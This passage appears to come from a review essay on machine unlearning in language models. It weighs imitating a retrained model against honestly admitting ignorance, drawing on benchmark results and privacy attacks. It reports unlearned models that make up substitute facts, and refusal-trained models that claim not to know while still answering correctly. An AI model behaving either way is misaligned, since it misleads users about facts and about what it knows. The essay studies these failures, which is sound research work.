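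*TULIP* takes a firmer position. In its example of the author born in Karachi, the retrained model invented a name, while LUNAR replied that the name "is not provided". *TULIP* grants that such refusals may be desirable for safety, but counts them as a departure from the goal of unlearning, which is for the model to behave as if it had never seen the data.

Privacy is the strongest argument for this standard. If an unlearned model behaved exactly like a retrained one, nobody could tell from its behavior that data had been deleted.

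Yuan and colleagues found that on TOFU, the retrained model made up 74% of its answers about the forgotten authors, counting only replies that answered the question directly and contradicted the true answer. An unlearned model that imitated the retrained model perfectly would make false statements just as often.

The retrained model's replies also had an average word overlap (ROUGE) of 0.41 with the true answers. Wrong replies can share words with the true answers, so this doesn't mean that the model knew 41% of the facts. For example, its reply about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents shares her name and the phrase "and her mother" with the true answer, but gets both parents' jobs wrong.

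The choice of standard changes how one reads such numbers. In another test, an NPO model had an overlap of 0.42 when its forget quality peaked at 0.92. A retrained model would score about the same overlap, though Yuan and colleagues took it as a sign of insufficient forgetting. More worryingly, they found that 27.5% of the NPO model's answers still implied the true one. They don't give the retrained model's rate, which would show how much of this was guessing.

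False details can harm people who asked to be forgotten, and Yuan and colleagues warn that a company could also face litigation if its model makes up such details after a deletion request. They therefore recommend that a model avoid the subject or show ignorance of it.

### Honesty as the standard

Gu and colleagues turn this concern into a definition of honest unlearning, borrowing two requirements from research on honesty in language models. "Self-knowledge" means that the model recognizes what it does and doesn't know, and "self-expression" means that it states this consistently. Under their definition, unlearning must remove the target knowledge, preserve the model's usefulness and honesty on other subjects, and leave it able to acknowledge what it no longer knows.

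A reply about the forgotten subject is dishonest under this definition if the model does any of the following:

- confidently reconstructs the forgotten knowledge
- makes up an explanation or a substitute fact
- admits ignorance once, but drops the admission when the user rewords the question or gently presses

Gu and colleagues give "Who's Harry Potter" as an example of a method that fails the second condition, and by the same reasoning AltPO fails it too. They argue that a made-up substitute misleads a user more than an admission of uncertainty does. They apply the definition only to factual or high-risk questions and allow for variety in creative writing.

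"Dishonest" is used broadly here. It covers a model that has lost a fact and guesses wrong, even though that model is mistaken and isn't hiding anything. It also covers a model that says "I don't know" while still able to pick out the right answer, which is closer to lying in the ordinary sense. Refusal training alone therefore isn't enough to make a model honest under this definition.

Chen and colleagues, who trained models that take images and text to refuse, set a similar goal called "honest ignorance". They add that the true answer should not become the model's last choice, since that would also reveal it. Their results may not meet this condition. After unlearning, a 4-billion-parameter model chose the right option on 1.7% of the forget-set questions, far below what guessing would normally score. Either the model was avoiding the right answer, or it declined to choose and the benchmark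 marked it wrong.

### Testing nine methods for honesty

Gu and colleagues tested refusals on about 1,200 questions from WMDP, using a program that searched replies for phrases such as "I don't know" or "unable to answer". They checked the program against GPT-4.1 mini's classifications of 4,000 replies. Of the replies the program flagged, GPT-4.1 mini also classified 87.6% as refusals.

After each refusal, they asked the model, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" They counted the refusal as maintained if the model answered "Yes" or refused again. About three-quarters of ReVa's refusals met this criterion.

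Gu and colleagues also ran a control for the multiple-choice test with "I don't know" as a fifth option, E. They replaced the text of option E with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California". A model that understands the option should choose it much less often after the change.

The nine methods included gradient ascent and NPO. Both were also tested with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique for making training results less sensitive to small changes in the weights. The table shows how well Zephyr-7B kept its other abilities. The third column counts correct answers to general-knowledge questions, and the last gives the share of replies that followed instructions on a commonsense quiz.

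| Method | MMLU | Correct answers | Followed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.5% | 1,591 | 99.0% |
| Refusal relabeling, answer preservation | 57.5% | 1,502 | 26.6% |
| RMU | 57.5% | 1,597 | 98.4% |
| BLUR | 57.7% | 1,560 | 98.4% |
| Maximum entropy + retain training | 54.0% | 1,496 | 98.4% |
| SimNPO | 49.5% | 1,332 | 95.4% |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 42.6% | 53 | 0.0% |
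| Gradient ascent + SAM | 45.7% | 53 | 0.0% |
| NPO | 43.7% | 53 | 0.0% |
| NPO + SAM | 42.4% | 53 | 0.0% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 57.6% | 1,592 | 94.6% |

None of the nine methods met the standard. Most of the gradient-ascent family left models with almost no ability to answer general questions. RMU, BLUR and maximum entropy preserved that ability much better, but their models refused only 1.4%, 8.8% and 3.6% of the questions about hazardous biology, respectively. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its risks to the heart, the RMU model made up a description.

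Refusal relabeling failed in a different way. After this training, a second model, with 8 billion parameters, refused to answer 15% of the questions and kept refusing on about a third of those in the follow-up. Its multiple-choice accuracy on the hazardous questions fell only from 71.1% to 70.7%, so the refusals hid knowledge the model still had.

The test with the irrelevant sentence showed that NPO's apparent success on the second model was an accident. The model had learned to avoid options A to D, which left only E. It chose "I don't know" 71.0% of the time, but it also chose the sentence about California 71.1% of the time. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options on each question, NPO's rates in their main comparison were 19.2% and 17.7%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

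ReVa did best in conversation, but in a longer test with reworded follow-up questions, its refusal rate fell from 64% in the first round to 25% in the fifth. ReVa also failed the multiple-choice test. In the only set of results that includes both rates, its model chose "I don't know" 3.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 3.5% of the time.

The follow-up question can also penalize consistent answers. Gu and colleagues trained the relabeled model on ten set replies, including "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism." In that reply, the model refuses to share information but doesn't claim to lack it. If it then answers "No" when asked whether it is sure it doesn't know, it hasn't contradicted itself or revealed anything, but the test counts this as abandoning the refusal. Some of the gap between relabeling and ReVa may therefore come from the wording of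 the refusals.

### Would a retrained model admit ignorance?

The two standards conflict only if a retrained model would make things up. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, argue that a well-behaved chat model declines to answer when it lacks the information, so refusal is a sign of successful unlearning. TOFU's retrained model is a poor guide here because its fine-tuning data consists of confident answers about invented authors and contains no admissions of ignorance. The 74% rate may partly result from that training.

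Sun and colleagues tried to produce refusals without training on any. Their method, DF-MCQ, uses 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each person to be forgotten, written by a language model, and trains the model to find every option equally likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DF-MCQ}} = \sum_{\text{forget}} D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(c \mid x)\,\|\,U\right) + \sum_{\text{retain}} D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(c \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(c \mid x)\right)$$

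Here c is the letter of an option and U gives each letter the same probability. The second term keeps the original predictions on questions about other people. The loss has no term for the wording of open-ended replies, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still refused 92.7% of open-ended questions about the forgotten people.

This result shows that a model can move from uncertainty to refusal without being trained on example refusals. The move may not be automatic, though, because Sun and colleagues repeatedly asked the model to write about the person during training and adjusted the learning rate so that it would reply that it had no information.

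Sun and colleagues' comparison with name replacement also suggests that results from one model may not generalize to another. After Liu and colleagues applied name replacement to Llama 2, the model apologized that it could find nothing about the humanist Benedetto Varchi. When Sun and colleagues applied the same method to Llama 3.1, the model said that Varchi was born in New York City. It also placed the German village of Rantzau, which it should have remembered, in the state of New York. Whether a model admits that it has lost a fact evidently depends on the base model and the details of training, so "behave like a retrained model" doesn't specify one kind of reply.

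### Uncertainty that the user can't see

Supporters of substitutes can reply that training on several different answers, as AltPO does, keeps the model from becoming certain of any one of them. But users don't see the answer's probability, so "Her father was a well-known actor" looks the same to them whether or not the model was nearly certain of it. A user who asked repeatedly might notice the answers changing, but only if the service samples its replies at random.

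Mekala and colleagues suggest filtering out low-confidence answers. The filter would need a threshold that blocks most invented answers without blocking true answers on other subjects, and we can't tell from averages whether one exists. The system would also need to give the user some reply in place of a blocked answer. If that reply admitted ignorance, the system would have adopted the honesty standard after all.

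Substitutes may also make the model less truthful on other subjects, an effect that Ye and colleagues compare with the way refusals spread. Refusals also reduced retained accuracy in their tests, though somewhat less. For each point of forgetting, Llama-3-8B lost 0.44 points of retained accuracy with refusal relabeling and 0.54 with refusal DPO, compared with 0.61 with AltPO.

### When a refusal gives the deletion away

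The best argument against refusals is that they can disclose the deletion request. How much a refusal discloses depends on how often the model refuses questions about everyone else. Suppose that 1% of little-known people have asked for deletion and that the model refuses 90% of questions about them. If it refuses only 2% of questions about the others, the chance that a refusal points to a deletion is

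$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.02} \approx 31\%$$

If the model admits ignorance on half of the questions about the others, the chance falls to about 2%. (All these numbers are invented.) A developer could therefore make refusals less revealing by teaching the model to admit ignorance about obscure people in general. The wording would have to be the same for everyone, because a stock phrase that appears only after a deletion would still reveal the deletion.

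Substitutes hide a deletion better from someone who sees only the current model, but they help less against someone who has used both versions. If the model's answer changes from "civil engineer" to "actor", that person has a clue that something was deleted. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) describes attacks that compare the original and unlearned models' output probabilities to infer whether an example was in the original training data. In several cases, these attacks worked better than attacking the original model alone.

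*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) extends the comparison to distinguish deleted, retained and never-seen examples. It also finds that unlearning can make retained examples easier to identify, so deleting one person's data may expose others whose data was kept. Plausible wording offers no obvious protection against attacks of this kind, because they rely on the model's predictions rather than on how well a reply reads.

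### Private facts, novels and hazardous knowledge

Both concerns are serious for private facts, because the person may want no false claims in circulation and no sign that they asked for deletion. A false answer can also harm a third party. The retrained model and TULIP both supplied the name Anaya Jehangir. If that name belonged to a real person, the reply would attach someone else's birthplace and date of birth to her. Of the replies discussed here, only an ordinary admission of ignorance could meet both concerns, provided the model gives it just as readily about other obscure people.

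Inventing answers does less harm when the subject is copyrighted fiction. A reader who is told that Harry Potter's best friends are a talking cat and a dragon is misinformed only about a novel, and a rights holder who objects to copying has little reason to mind. It would also look odd for a model to say it doesn't know a world-famous character. If the only legal problem is that the model recites the text, the developer may not need to remove the facts, as Russinovich and Salem's *Obliviate* assumes.

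Secrecy matters less with hazardous knowledge, since a developer may be happy to announce that its model can no longer help with weapons. False statements are a bigger concern, because a student or a patient may act on them. *Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) warns that invented answers are especially harmful when readers take them as authoritative. A third option is for the model to decline to discuss the subject. Unlike "I don't know", that reply remains true even if some of the knowledge survives.

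ELM's changes of subject meet neither standard, because they differ from what a retrained model would write and don't tell the user that the knowledge is missing. They are closest in spirit to declining to answer, and a developer could bring them closer by making the inserted sentence an open refusal.

### What experiments could settle

Researchers could measure several parts of the dispute. They could train a small chat model to admit ignorance when it lacks information, leave some people out of its training data, and count how often it invents facts about them. A low count would mean the two standards mostly agree for well-trained models. Researchers could also show substitute answers to readers and record how many believe them, or ask people to guess from a model's replies which names had been deleted.

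These results would show how large each harm is, but weighing one against the other depends on values. People may disagree about whether avoiding a false statement about themselves is worth a greater risk of revealing that they requested deletion. A company that handles individual deletion requests could ask each person which risk they would rather take.
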